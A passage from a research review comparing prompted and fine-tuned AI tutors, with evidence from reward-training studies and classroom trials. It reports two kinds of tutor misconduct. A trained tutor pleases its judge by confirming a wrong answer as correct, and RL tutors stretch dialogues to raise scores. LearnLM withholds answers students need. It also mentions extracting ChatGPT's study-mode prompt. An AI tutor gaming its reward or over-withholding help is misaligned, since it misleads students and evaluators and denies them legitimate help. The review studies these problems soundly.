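With λ = 0.75, the tutor more than doubled the untuned model's effect on student success and leaked answers about a third as often. GPT-4o helped students more than the trained tutor did but leaked answers three times as often, and some of its advantage presumably came from students repeating what it had told them. Leakage did not always fall as λ rose. It was 18% at λ = 1, higher than at 0.75, so differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

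The baselines' tutoring prompt told them not to reveal the answer "at any point in time", and many models still did. But the prompt was only a few sentences long and left out most of what the judges looked for, such as asking questions, not solving key steps and letting the student do most of the talking. Training optimised the 7B model for these criteria, which the larger models were never given. The study shows that a reward can improve a small model a lot, but not how well GPT-4o could have done with the judges' criteria in its prompt.

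General ability fell only slightly in the version the researchers tested most fully, which gave every rejected dialogue a fixed negative reward. Its score fell from 77.9% to 77.3% on MMLU, from 86.8% to 86.1% on GSM8K (school word problems), and from 75.4% to 73.6% on a set of competition problems. With supervised fine-tuning, the last two scores fell to 79.5% and 66.0%, but it used a learning rate 40 times as high, which could account for some of the drop.

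The researchers conclude that training did not reduce the model's problem-solving ability, but one of their results is an exception. On the problem-solving part of MathTutorBench, a separate test of tutoring skills, the λ = 0.75 version scored 79%, down from 87% before training. The researchers recommended this version as a good balance.

### A fairer match against prompted models

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the prompted models a better chance. The untuned Qwen3 30B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash all received the same instruction to teach Socratically. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3 30B by reinforcement learning, using a judge that scored eight aspects of each dialogue, including accuracy, leakage, guidance and emotional support. Experienced teachers then compared complete dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them.

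The teachers preferred the trained tutor in 64% of comparisons with its untuned original and preferred the original in 31%. The trained tutor won 38% and lost 52% of comparisons with GPT-5.1, and won 38% and lost 56% with Gemini. Training therefore improved a fairly small model beyond what the shared prompt could do, but teachers still preferred larger models that had only the prompt. Because the models differ in size, these results don't cleanly compare the methods, though a school choosing a tutor may care more about which one teachers prefer than about why.

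### TACT and English conversation

A language tutor often has to decide whether to correct a student, because a small mistake may matter less than keeping the conversation going. In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3.5 model to make these decisions. Their data came from 260 online chat lessons between two teachers and 13 learners of English. The researchers labelled the teachers' replies using a set of 13 strategies, such as giving a hint, pointing out an error or supplying the correct answer.

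The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on only about 6% of the 2,702 training examples. They then used GRPO to reward individual replies. A DeepSeek model, given the real teacher's reply and its strategy labels, scored each reply on five measures: choice of teaching move, learner agency, accuracy, tone and conciseness. The average of these scores, scaled from 0 to 1, was the main part of the reward. Smaller terms rewarded suitable format and strategy, and a reply lost a full point for leaking or helping too much.

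The test used 78 moments from real lessons. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tutor | Overall | Learner agency | Accuracy | Leaks or helps too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, untuned | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 35% |
| TACT's trained tutor | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 27% |

The model scored 0.66 after the light supervised stage alone, so nearly all the improvement came from the reward. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than imitation in general, because the model had so little imitation training.

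The trained tutor's lead over the large models is much less convincing than its improvement over its starting point. The same DeepSeek model provided the reward and graded the test, using nearly the same criteria. The large models, though strong, were also not always prompted well. Each test item used one of three prompts, the shortest of which was just "You are an English tutor. Write the next teacher response in the conversation." The longest included instructions to avoid over-answering and keep replies concise, but none explained the 13 strategies.

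The researchers also had 50 learners chat with four tutors without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, the learners gave the trained tutor 5.54, the same model before training 5.15, DeepSeek V4 Pro 5.47 and GLM-5.2 5.45. The two larger models did slightly better at helping learners correct themselves. The ratings are valuable because they come from real learners, but they measure how the conversations felt, and the trained tutor's lead over the larger models is tiny.

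Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is closely tied to their training criteria. As a check, they cite small gains on most of four outside benchmarks, with a larger gain on MRBench. They also agree that a good next reply doesn't guarantee long-term learning.

### How a simulated student differs from a real one

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward depends on a simulated student that is unusually easy to teach. It is told that it will be tested and that it is best to collaborate with the teacher. It never acts bored or hides its confusion. Its weights don't change, but it can still read the whole conversation during the final test, so it can reuse any step the tutor mentioned. The test is also the same problem they have just discussed. A real student would have to remember the method and apply it to a new problem.

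The researchers recognise most of this. They write that a delayed test on new problems would be a better measure, and that a single student model may not reflect the diversity of real learners. They advise testing the tutor with users before deployment.

A more realistic simulation may need training on real students' work. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to imitate individual chess players, using their past games as a guide. It predicted their next move 23% of the time, compared with 51% for a 4B model trained on players' records. The gap was much smaller in multiple-choice maths, where GPT-5.4 matched students' answers 61% of the time and the trained model 64%.

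They then trained a chess tutor with each simulator. Competitive players judged 72% of the tutor's replies free of misleading errors when GPT-5.4 had played the student, 76% with no reinforcement learning, and 91% with the trained simulator. A poor simulated student may have made the tutor slightly worse, although the study had only 74 sets of ratings. The reward used with the trained simulator also penalised explanations that misdescribed the board and favoured the intended teaching style, so the 91% isn't all due to a better student.

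Even this simulator learns too readily. After reading a tutor's advice, it switched to the correct move 91% of the time. The researchers count this as success because they score whether the simulator reaches the tutor's intended move, not whether the real player would have. Real students often misunderstand good advice, and a tutor trained on students who rarely do gets little training in what to try when advice fails.

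Chang and colleagues also asked experts to tell real students from simulated ones by single replies. The experts were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The trained tutor still outperformed the untuned one with two other simulators, which makes it less likely that it had only learned the quirks of one simulated student. However, all three simulators were language models. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* calls the need for a believable simulated student the most overlooked problem in training and testing these tutors.

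### Pleasing the judge

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior raises the score, including behavior its designers didn't intend. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' system, the "helpfulness" judge scores only style, such as short messages and a natural tone. Correctness affects the reward only through the student's final answers.

One of the paper's examples of good teaching shows the risk. A student meant to square a number but pressed the square-root key and got 9, so the original number was 81 and the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The trained tutor leads the student to 81, calls it the answer, and adds that "we're not giving the answer away". It then congratulates the student for working it out alone. The dialogue has short messages, questions and encouragement, but the answer is wrong. DeepSeek V3 gets 6,561 in the paper's example of bad teaching, where it solves the whole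 problem for the student.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn about this kind of shortcut. To guard against it, they required several favourable verdicts in training and used other judges and datasets in testing. One of these judges, MathTutorBench's scoring model, may not help much. Chang and colleagues found that it matched teachers' preferences on 51% of 300 pairs of dialogues, about the same as guessing, though it may do better on the single replies it was designed for. Chang and colleagues' own judge matched teachers' preferences on 82% of pairs overall, but on 69% of those that were close.

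Petukhova and colleagues found similar problems with their judges. A small scoring model rated 92% of replies from SocraticLM, an older tutor, as giving the student something to act on, though many were general questions that ignored the student's mistake. GPT-5 rated 65% of SocraticLM's replies as actionable, but it scored its own replies much higher than the small model did, rating 76% of them as actionable rather than 20%.

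*To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), a paper on simulating students, cites evidence that both reward models and model judges become much less accurate as interactions get longer. This weakens one of the main arguments for scoring a whole lesson at once.

### When withholding becomes the goal

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained a tutor on the judges' verdicts alone, leaving out the student's success. It leaked solutions in only 3.4% of dialogues, but student success rose by just 7.6 points, a smaller gain than with the untuned model. LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked even less and helped less. The researchers suggest LearnLM may avoid leaks too strongly, which limits its usefulness when students need more direct guidance.

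Including the student's success in the reward counters this, but a tutor can still drag out the conversation. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning increased the average dialogue from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. The judge's scores also went up, so it evidently did not penalize the extra questions much. The researchers then reduced the reward for dialogues that ran longer than the shortest completed one on the same problem. The average fell to 6.9 rounds and the overall score rose slightly, although the scores for guidance and adapting to the student dropped.

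TACT addresses the problem reply by reply. Its judge sees what the real teacher did at that moment, so a direct explanation can earn full marks if the teacher also explained. The reward depends on human judgements about when to help, which someone has to collect and label for every subject. It also reflects the habits of the two teachers who gave the lessons.

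## Training a model to follow teachers' instructions, and the cost of upkeep

Most fine-tuned tutors, like TACT's, learned one way of teaching, so a school that prefers another has to retrain the model. Google's team built LearnLM-Tutor this way, but in December 2024 it changed its goal to a model that would follow whatever teaching instructions a prompt contained. The team's second report, *LearnLM*, calls this pedagogical instruction following.

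### One mistake, three correct replies

A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 might write 3x = 25. To train a model in a single teaching style, a developer might collect replies such as "What happened to the 5?" and make them more probable. Every example then pushes the model towards asking a question.

In pedagogical instruction following, each training conversation starts with its own system instruction, which describes the teaching in that conversation. The same mistake can therefore appear with different target replies, as in this made-up set:

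| System instruction | Target reply |
|---|---|
| Never correct a mistake yourself. Ask a question that helps the student find it. | What happened to the 5? |
| The test is tomorrow. Correct slips at once and keep moving. | Subtract the 5, so 3x = 15. What is x? |
| After a mistake, demonstrate the step on a similar problem. | For 2x + 3 = 11, I'd subtract 3 to get 2x = 8. Now try yours again. |

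Single-style training raises p(y | x; θ), the probability of the reply y given the conversation x. The new method raises p(y | s, x; θ), where s is the instruction. If the three replies were equally common, a model given no instruction could do no better than assign each a probability of one third, for an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. With the instructions, it can bring the loss close to zero, but only by using them to predict the reply.

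This is also why the instructions have to be specific. "Be a good tutor" fits all three replies equally well, so it doesn't help the model predict any of them. Google's team found that vague instructions like this were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore them.

The team then added reinforcement learning. Raters judged how well the model's replies followed the instructions, the team trained a reward model on those judgements, and further training made high-scoring replies more likely. The team found this significantly more effective than supervised fine-tuning, which helped only "somewhat". It plausibly attributes this to raters' ability to pick up subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

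The timing of the training also changed. LearnLM-Tutor got its teaching data after Gemini's normal training had finished. For the new model, LearnLM, the team mixed the teaching data into each later stage of Gemini's own training, an approach it calls co-training, to add new behaviour without the model losing its reasoning ability, factual accuracy or safety. An assistant should usually answer at once and a tutor often shouldn't, so the two sets of examples would contradict each other without system instructions to show which situation applies.

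### What schools and developers asked for

After its first report, Google's team heard from schools, companies, non-profits and government agencies, and held more than 20 follow-up interviews. Good tutoring behaviour in one setting could be wrong in another. Developers most often wanted a model to follow their instructions, even when a student tried to get around them. The team also concluded that fine-tuning a model for each product could work in the short term but was impractical because of the cost, the maintenance and how quickly the underlying models improve.

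The team's test scenarios show how much instructions can differ. In one, the teacher of an introductory programming course wants short replies that guide students without giving them code, and twice threatens to fire the tutor. In another, a student is preparing for a debate on nationalism, and the tutor should follow the student's requests while suggesting further things to learn.

The scenarios also differ in whose wishes come first, which a strict ranking of instructions would not capture. In a classroom, the tutor should follow the teacher's instructions whatever the student says. When someone studies alone through a company's app, the tutor has some leeway to defer to the learner.

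### The 2024 comparison with other models

The team tested LearnLM on 49 scenarios. Experienced tutors played the students, each talking to LearnLM and one other model in random order without knowing which was which. Both models received the same system instructions. This produced 2,360 conversations. Other teaching experts then compared the conversations in pairs, with about three experts per pair.

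On average, the experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built on, by 13%. They answered on a seven-point scale from a strong preference for one tutor to a strong preference for the other. The percentages, which are not win rates, appear to be the average answer as a share of the maximum. If so, a 13% preference is about 0.4 points, where a slight preference counts as 1.

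The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most useful today, even though both models are long out of date. The two models had the same starting point and were given the same prompt, so the modest gain came from the added training. This makes it one of the fairer comparisons of prompting with training.

The people who played students had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of their comments, 34% of those who preferred LearnLM mentioned whether a tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% of those who preferred the other model. One participant complained that LearnLM held back answers when the student clearly needed them.

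The test is a weaker measure of flexibility, the goal of the new method, because the experts scored every conversation on one general rubric. A model with a single, fairly Socratic style could do well on much of that rubric. A more direct test would give a model opposite instructions for the same student and check whether its teaching changed.

In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment, LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a later version of LearnLM, almost never broke the prompt's ban on revealing the answer, but it also helped the simulated student very little. This is some evidence that a model trained to follow teachers' instructions will also follow one that is too strict, which makes whoever writes the prompt more responsible for the result.

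### The 2025 arena

Google then added LearnLM's capabilities to its main Gemini models. In May 2025 it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with four rivals in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), using a design much like the earlier one. 189 educators played students in 1,333 blind match-ups between two models, and 206 experts then made 4,306 assessments, an average of 3.2 per match-up. Every model in a scenario had the same system instructions and learning materials.

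The experts judged Gemini the better tutor in 73.2% of its match-ups, excluding ties. It won 82% against GPT-4o, 74% against OpenAI's o3, 71% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% against ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then used in the ChatGPT app.

The educators playing students again differed, rating Gemini level with ChatGPT-4o when asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a poor tutor. Using students' ratings to improve a tutor may therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

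Gemini's lead seems to have come more from what it did after finding a mistake than from being better at spotting mistakes. On a Khan Academy test of whether a tutor can tell right answers from wrong ones, Gemini scored 87.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 85.8%, with Claude slightly ahead on the wrong answers.

It is unclear how much of the lead came from the teaching data, because the arena had no version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. Google also wrote the scenarios, ran the study and had spent two years training models towards similar principles of teaching. Because the judging was blind, judges couldn't favour a model for its name, but they could still favour the kind of teaching that Google's rubric describes.

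The two versions of GPT-4o show how much a general update can improve a model. Gemini's odds of winning were about 4.5 to 1 against the older GPT-4o and 1.6 to 1 against ChatGPT-4o. The arena's ranking method assumes that odds multiply across matchups, so these figures imply that ChatGPT-4o would beat the older version about 74% of the time, an advantage as large as Gemini's over o3.

Google's lead may not have lasted. In Northcutt and colleagues' 2026 test with sparse prompts, Anthropic's models showed good teaching behaviours most often. In Chang and colleagues' study, teachers compared Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 with the same specially trained tutor, and the two models did about equally well. Neither study repeated the arena comparison, and tests with sparse prompts mainly measure default behaviour, so it is unclear which current model best follows detailed teaching instructions.

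### How the study modes work

The arena left out the learning modes in the companies' apps, although many students use them. OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode ran on system instructions the company wrote with teachers, scientists and teaching experts. OpenAI chose this approach so that it could learn quickly from students' feedback, and accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked best.

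The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published part of what is probably the actual prompt in *OpenAI*, a blog post about the launch. He had asked ChatGPT for it in several ways and got the same text each time. The prompt instructs the model to ask about the user's goals and school level, to aim for a 10th-grade student if the user doesn't reply, and to mix explanations with questions and activities. It also forbids, in capital letters, doing the user's work for them.

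Much of the prompt leaves the difficult decisions to the model. Even a rule like "Don't answer homework questions" requires the model to guess whether a question is homework. The model must also give hints and small steps, with no definition of "small." A prompt this short can work only if the model already has a reasonable idea of what a good hint looks like.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) still described study mode as a set of custom system instructions. By then, OpenAI had tested two variants of the mode on students in the same trial. Making two variants is fairly easy with prompts, but training two versions of a flagship model for one experiment would be excessively expensive.

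More recent changes affect when students get study mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) describes reminders that redirect teenagers to study mode when they seem to be trying to shortcut an assignment. Parents or teenagers can also choose hours when the mode is on by default. By October, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, ChatGPT for Teens applied automatically to accounts identified as under 18. No teaching prompt can stop a student from switching the mode off and asking again, and these features address that weakness. In the August announcement, OpenAI did not say whether it had carried out its plan to train the behaviour into the model.

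Google's version, Guided Learning, relies more on training. The launch announcement, *Guided Learning in Gemini*, describes LearnLM's capabilities as "infused in Gemini". Guided Learning grew out of Learning Coach, a ready-made custom version of Gemini. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* reports that Learning Coach users liked having a study partner but "didn't want to have to be prompt engineers to get it".

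Tech & Learning's *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, updated in July 2026, still describes the mode as built on LearnLM, and LearnLM as designed for teaching from the ground up. The second claim is misleading because the 2024 version of LearnLM was adapted from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Guided Learning probably also has a prompt, since Perczel and colleagues noticed that it tends to ask one question per message.

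Anthropic's learning mode also works through system prompts. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, learning mode removes the usual prompt's instructions to be efficient and has the model look for good moments to teach, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports that Claude then occasionally stops and leaves a marker where the user should write five to ten lines of code. Removing the efficiency instructions matters because the model would otherwise have to choose between speed and patience.

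Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* describes Anthropic's learning mode for students as a set of templates that they can edit. The university's example for a calculus course, *Claude Learning Mode Prompt Sample* (2025), covers a student who asks for flashcards without uploading any course material. Claude should point out that the material is missing and offer either to wait for it or to give a demonstration using general calculus. Such a small detail of one product wouldn't justify training a model, but a prompt can cover it in a few lines. However, a student who can edit the template can also delete the rule against giving answers.

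### Training a model to behave as if the prompt were there

OpenAI hasn't explained how it would move study mode's behaviour into its models. One way to do this is context distillation, which trains a model to reply without a long prompt the way it would with one.

The developer starts with two copies of the same model. The first has weights θ₀, which stay fixed, and reads the long prompt s before the conversation x. The second has weights θ and reads only x. The first copy writes a reply, and at each token the developer compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. Training then changes θ to reduce the total difference:

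L(θ) = Σ D( p(· | s, x, y_<t; θ₀) ‖ p(· | x, y_<t; θ) )

Here y_<t is the reply up to that point, the sum runs over all tokens in the reply, and D is the same KL divergence that Zhang and colleagues used to compare tutors' actions.

Suppose the student has written 3x = 25, and the reply can start with "What", "Now" or something else. With the long prompt, the first copy gives these options probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. Without it, the second copy gives them 5%, 60% and 35%. The divergence is

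0.7 · ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.35) ≈ 1.56.

If training moves the second copy to 60%, 15% and 25%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The second copy then tends to start with a question without being asked.

The method needs plenty of realistic student messages but no teacher-written replies, because the prompted copy writes the replies. Some of the messages should come from long conversations and insistent students. Otherwise the second copy learns how the prompt affects a first reply but little about its effect late in a conversation.

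A distilled tutor also inherits the prompted tutor's faults. If the prompted tutor gives away the answer in 5% of its replies, the distilled one will learn to do so about as often. A developer can have a checker discard the bad replies and use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest, which might produce a tutor more reliable than the prompted one. But distillation can't add knowledge of teaching that the prompted model never showed.

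Scarlatos and colleagues trained a small Llama model to imitate a prompted GPT-4o. This is similar to context distillation but not a pure case of it, because GPT-4o is also a much stronger model. Imitation can also make a model a worse tutor, as happened when Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to imitate a prompted Qwen model.

A model like ChatGPT's uses the same weights for a student who needs a hint and an engineer who needs the answer, so the teaching behaviour can't always be on. The developer could keep a short instruction such as "Study mode" in the training data in place of the long prompt, and mix in ordinary requests without it. The model would then learn both behaviours and when to use each, much as LearnLM did. Including some varied instructions from teachers would help it keep following those too.

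### What a shorter prompt saves

The usual financial argument for distillation is that the model no longer has to process a long prompt before every reply. The savings depend mainly on the provider's prices. Suppose a message involves 1,500 tokens of conversation and a 150-token reply, at illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

| Tutor | Cost per message | Cost of 10 million messages |
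|---|---|---|
| 2,000-token prompt, full price | $0.00425 | $42,500 |
| 2,000-token prompt, 90% discount on the repeated prompt | $0.00245 | $24,500 |
| Distilled model with 100-token prompt, same prices | $0.00235 | $23,500 |
| Distilled model with 100-token prompt, double prices | $0.00470 | $47,000 |

With a discount for repeated text, distillation saves only $1,000 over 10 million messages, about as many as CS50 analysed. If the provider charges twice as much to run a customised model, distillation costs more than using the prompt at full price. A single school sends far fewer messages, so it would struggle to recover even a small training bill. The savings matter more when a company runs its own models for millions of students, or when the prompt contains dozens of example dialogues.

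Staff time can cost more than computing. Training GuideLM cost $250, but the teaching assistants who filtered its data would have needed more than 40 hours at one minute per question-and-answer pair. A prompt also takes time to write and test, but a developer can start with a rough one and improve it while students are using it.

### Who can change the tutor, and what happens when the model changes

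Suppose teachers complain that the tutor asks too many questions before a test. How quickly anyone can fix this depends on where the behaviour comes from.

| | Long prompt | Separate fine-tuned tutor | Main model trained to follow teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the teaching | Anyone who can edit the prompt | Whoever has the data and can train the model | Teachers, through the prompt; only the developer can change how well the model follows it |
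| Time to make a change | Minutes, plus testing | Days or weeks | Minutes for the prompt, months for the training |
| Data needed | A few test conversations | Hundreds or thousands of good dialogues | Varied instructions, matching dialogues and human ratings |
| When the underlying model is replaced | Test and adjust the prompt | Train and test again | The developer trains the new model; teachers test their prompts |

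The third option suits schools well because they keep control of the teaching while the model's developer pays for the training. But it depends on a company choosing to include teaching data when it trains its main model. A school can't add that data itself, and it has no say in whether a later version includes less of it.

The last row matters a great deal because new models come out often. Google's team chose the competing models for its 2024 comparison as of 1 October, and all of them had newer versions by the time it published the results in December.

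A prompt is easy to move to a new model, but its effect may change. This may be why CS50's duck began writing code more often after it switched to GPT-4o.

Fine-tuned weights usually can't be transferred to a new model. Training fits a LoRA adapter to one model's weight matrices. If the new model's matrices have a different size, the adapter can't be added. If they have the same size, the adapter may still have unpredictable effects, because the new model uses its weights differently. The developer can keep the training dialogues and run the training again, but the result may no longer be worth the effort, as LearnLM-Tutor's shrinking lead over prompting suggests.

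A school can put off this work by staying with the old model. If it runs an open model on its own computers, it can keep that model indefinitely, though it misses later improvements. If it rents a model, it has to switch when the provider withdraws it.

Whichever method it uses, a school can make switching models easier by saving a few dozen conversations in which the tutor's next reply matters, including some where the student needs a direct explanation. Teachers can run these through the new model and compare its replies with the old ones before any student uses it.

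## What students learn from prompted and fine-tuned tutors

A school can use saved conversations to check whether a new tutor behaves like the old one, but not whether students learn from either. A tutor that follows a teaching norm does not necessarily improve learning. It might let students try first in every exchange and still teach them nothing, because they guess until it confirms an answer. Another tutor might break the norm by solving 3x + 5 = 20 in full, and the student might study the solution and then solve the next equation alone. To find out which tutor teaches better, the school needs to test students without any tutor.

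### Why practice scores can mislead

A practice score measures the combined performance of the student and the tool, so it can rise while the student learns less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) explains this with a model of a student who writes an essay to learn about a topic. The student divides effort between reading and writing. Both build knowledge, and writing also produces the essay.

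In this model, AI can both tutor the student and write the essay. As a tutor, it explains difficult passages, so the student learns more from each minute of reading. When it writes the essay, extra work by the student no longer improves the result, so the student puts less effort into both reading and writing and learns less, even if the essay gets a better mark.

Contractor and Reyes saw signs of this in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without AI.

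The students who had AI do the work for them scored 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above the no-AI group on the first essay and 0.14 SD below it on the second. SD measures how widely scores vary, and a gain of 0.2 SD would move an average student ahead of about 58% of the others. Only about six students used AI purely in this way, and they chose to do so, so the figures illustrate the model more than they confirm it.

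### Two prompts in Turkish maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

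The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. The other two also had GPT-4, either as "GPT Base" or as "GPT Tutor". Staff in the room kept students off other websites, but students received the model's replies directly.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both prompts. The GPT Base prompt included the current problem, the goal of tutoring the student through it, and the line "Please follow the student's instructions carefully". So even the plain version was told to tutor, but it would usually give the answer to a student who asked for it.

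GPT Tutor's prompt was far more detailed. Its general rules included:

- Ask what the student has done so far and where they are stuck before helping.
- Give as little information as possible at first, and more if the student still struggles. A hint can include the next step.
- Never give the full solution, and ignore attempts to override this rule.
- Say whether an answer is correct, and ask a student who solved the problem without help to explain how.

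The prompt also contained material that teachers had written for each problem. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps leading to it. It also included a suggestion to open with a question about the slopes of parallel lines and a warning that a student might take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

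The table shows average scores as a percentage of full marks. For the two AI groups, each score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about where they would have been without AI. The careful prompt therefore prevented harm but did not improve learning. The margin of error on its exam effect runs from about −3 to +2 points, so it may have had a small benefit but not a large one.

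GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores even though it withheld solutions. It could still confirm answers and reveal the next step whenever a student was stuck, so a persistent student could finish a problem without being able to repeat it alone.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm from GPT Base. They think it more likely that students used it as a "crutch" and copied its answers without working through them. Students also had an incentive to copy, because practice counted towards their grades. GPT Base's mistakes could also have misled students, since it gave the correct answer only 51% of the time when asked "What is the answer?", the most common student message. But problems on which it made more logical errors did not show a larger drop in the matching exam scores.

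Both groups used GPT-4, so comparing them isolates the effect of the prompt on learning. Students with the better prompt scored 5 points (0.18 SD) higher on the exam. It's unclear which part of the prompt mattered, because GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and hints as well as the rules about withholding answers. The solutions would probably matter less now, since a current model would rarely get these problems wrong, but the teachers' notes on likely mistakes might still help.

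The exam also came at the end of the same session, so even the part of this result about lasting learning covers less than an hour. Students judged their own learning poorly. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Plain ChatGPT can help too

In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students with ordinary ChatGPT learned more than students without AI. On an unaided test straight after studying, the no-AI group averaged 56.3%, and the ChatGPT group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the ChatGPT group was still 3.9 points ahead, although a gap that size could be due to chance. Some students with AI broke the rules during the first test, which could account for about a fifth of the 7.2-point gain, but nobody broke them in the second session.

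ChatGPT had no teaching prompt here, so the difference from Turkey probably comes from how students used it. Most conversations with GPT Base included a request for the answer or just a copy of the question. At Middlebury, 61% of the students who used only AI used it to help them understand or improve their own work. They were also undergraduates in a quiet room with a fixed amount of time and little else to do. Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere may use AI to finish sooner and spend the time saved on something other than studying.

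These results make OpenAI's trial of study mode hard to interpret. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups had different versions of study mode, and a control group used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The nominal study time before each exam was 40 minutes, and OpenAI's analysis included everyone who had access to study mode, however little they used it.

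Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, in relative terms. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher than the control group, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from chance. Technical problems had reduced some students' study time. OpenAI describes both results as early.

The control group had no AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of study mode's instructions from the effect of having ChatGPT at all. Ordinary ChatGPT raised scores at Middlebury by 7.2 points, or about 13%, nearly as large a percentage gain as study mode's in microeconomics. The tests and students were different, but the similar gains show why the trial needed a group with ordinary ChatGPT.

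Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the one in Turkey, that held the AI tool constant and randomly varied how learners used it. In four of them, steering learners to do their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the fifth, a scaffolded tutor did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

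This is decent evidence that steering can help, but only some of the six experiments changed the model's instructions. Others gave the students advice or had them take notes, so a school might get part of the benefit of a better tutor by changing the assignment.

### Tutors built around a course

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested a prompted tutor in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* gives the sample as 194 students. The students either worked with the tutor at home or attended a class where they solved problems together and got feedback from an instructor.

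The tutor's prompts included step-by-step answers. According to KQED, they also instructed the tutor to have students try a problem before revealing the answer, and Kestin supplied the same feedback notes he planned to use in class.

Students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, the 2024 preprint, reports gains more than twice those of the class. The result is impressive because the class was already good, but the two groups differed in much more than the tutor's instructions. Students using the tutor at home had one-to-one help and could work at their own pace. A third group using the same model and physics notes, without the teaching rules, would have shown what those rules added.

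The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the researchers see the tutor mainly as a way to introduce difficult material, which would free class time for advanced problems and group work.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied AI tools built by many different instructors. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce AI immediately or one term later, then compared the two groups on how much their exam scores had changed since earlier terms.

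Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with AI (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59). Students took the exams under supervision and without AI. Neither engagement nor satisfaction changed detectably, so the improvement would not have shown up in students' ratings, just as the harm in Turkey did not.

The instructors built a range of tools, including Socratic coaches, practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Most had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. The instructors supervised the tools by revising them during the term rather than checking each reply. The revisions did not always work, and one instructor told the researchers, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details".

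Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but the trial had no group with a generic tutor, and it was too small to compare one design with another. Instructors who spent weeks planning how to use AI may also have improved the rest of the course.

### A fine-tuned tutor with human supervision

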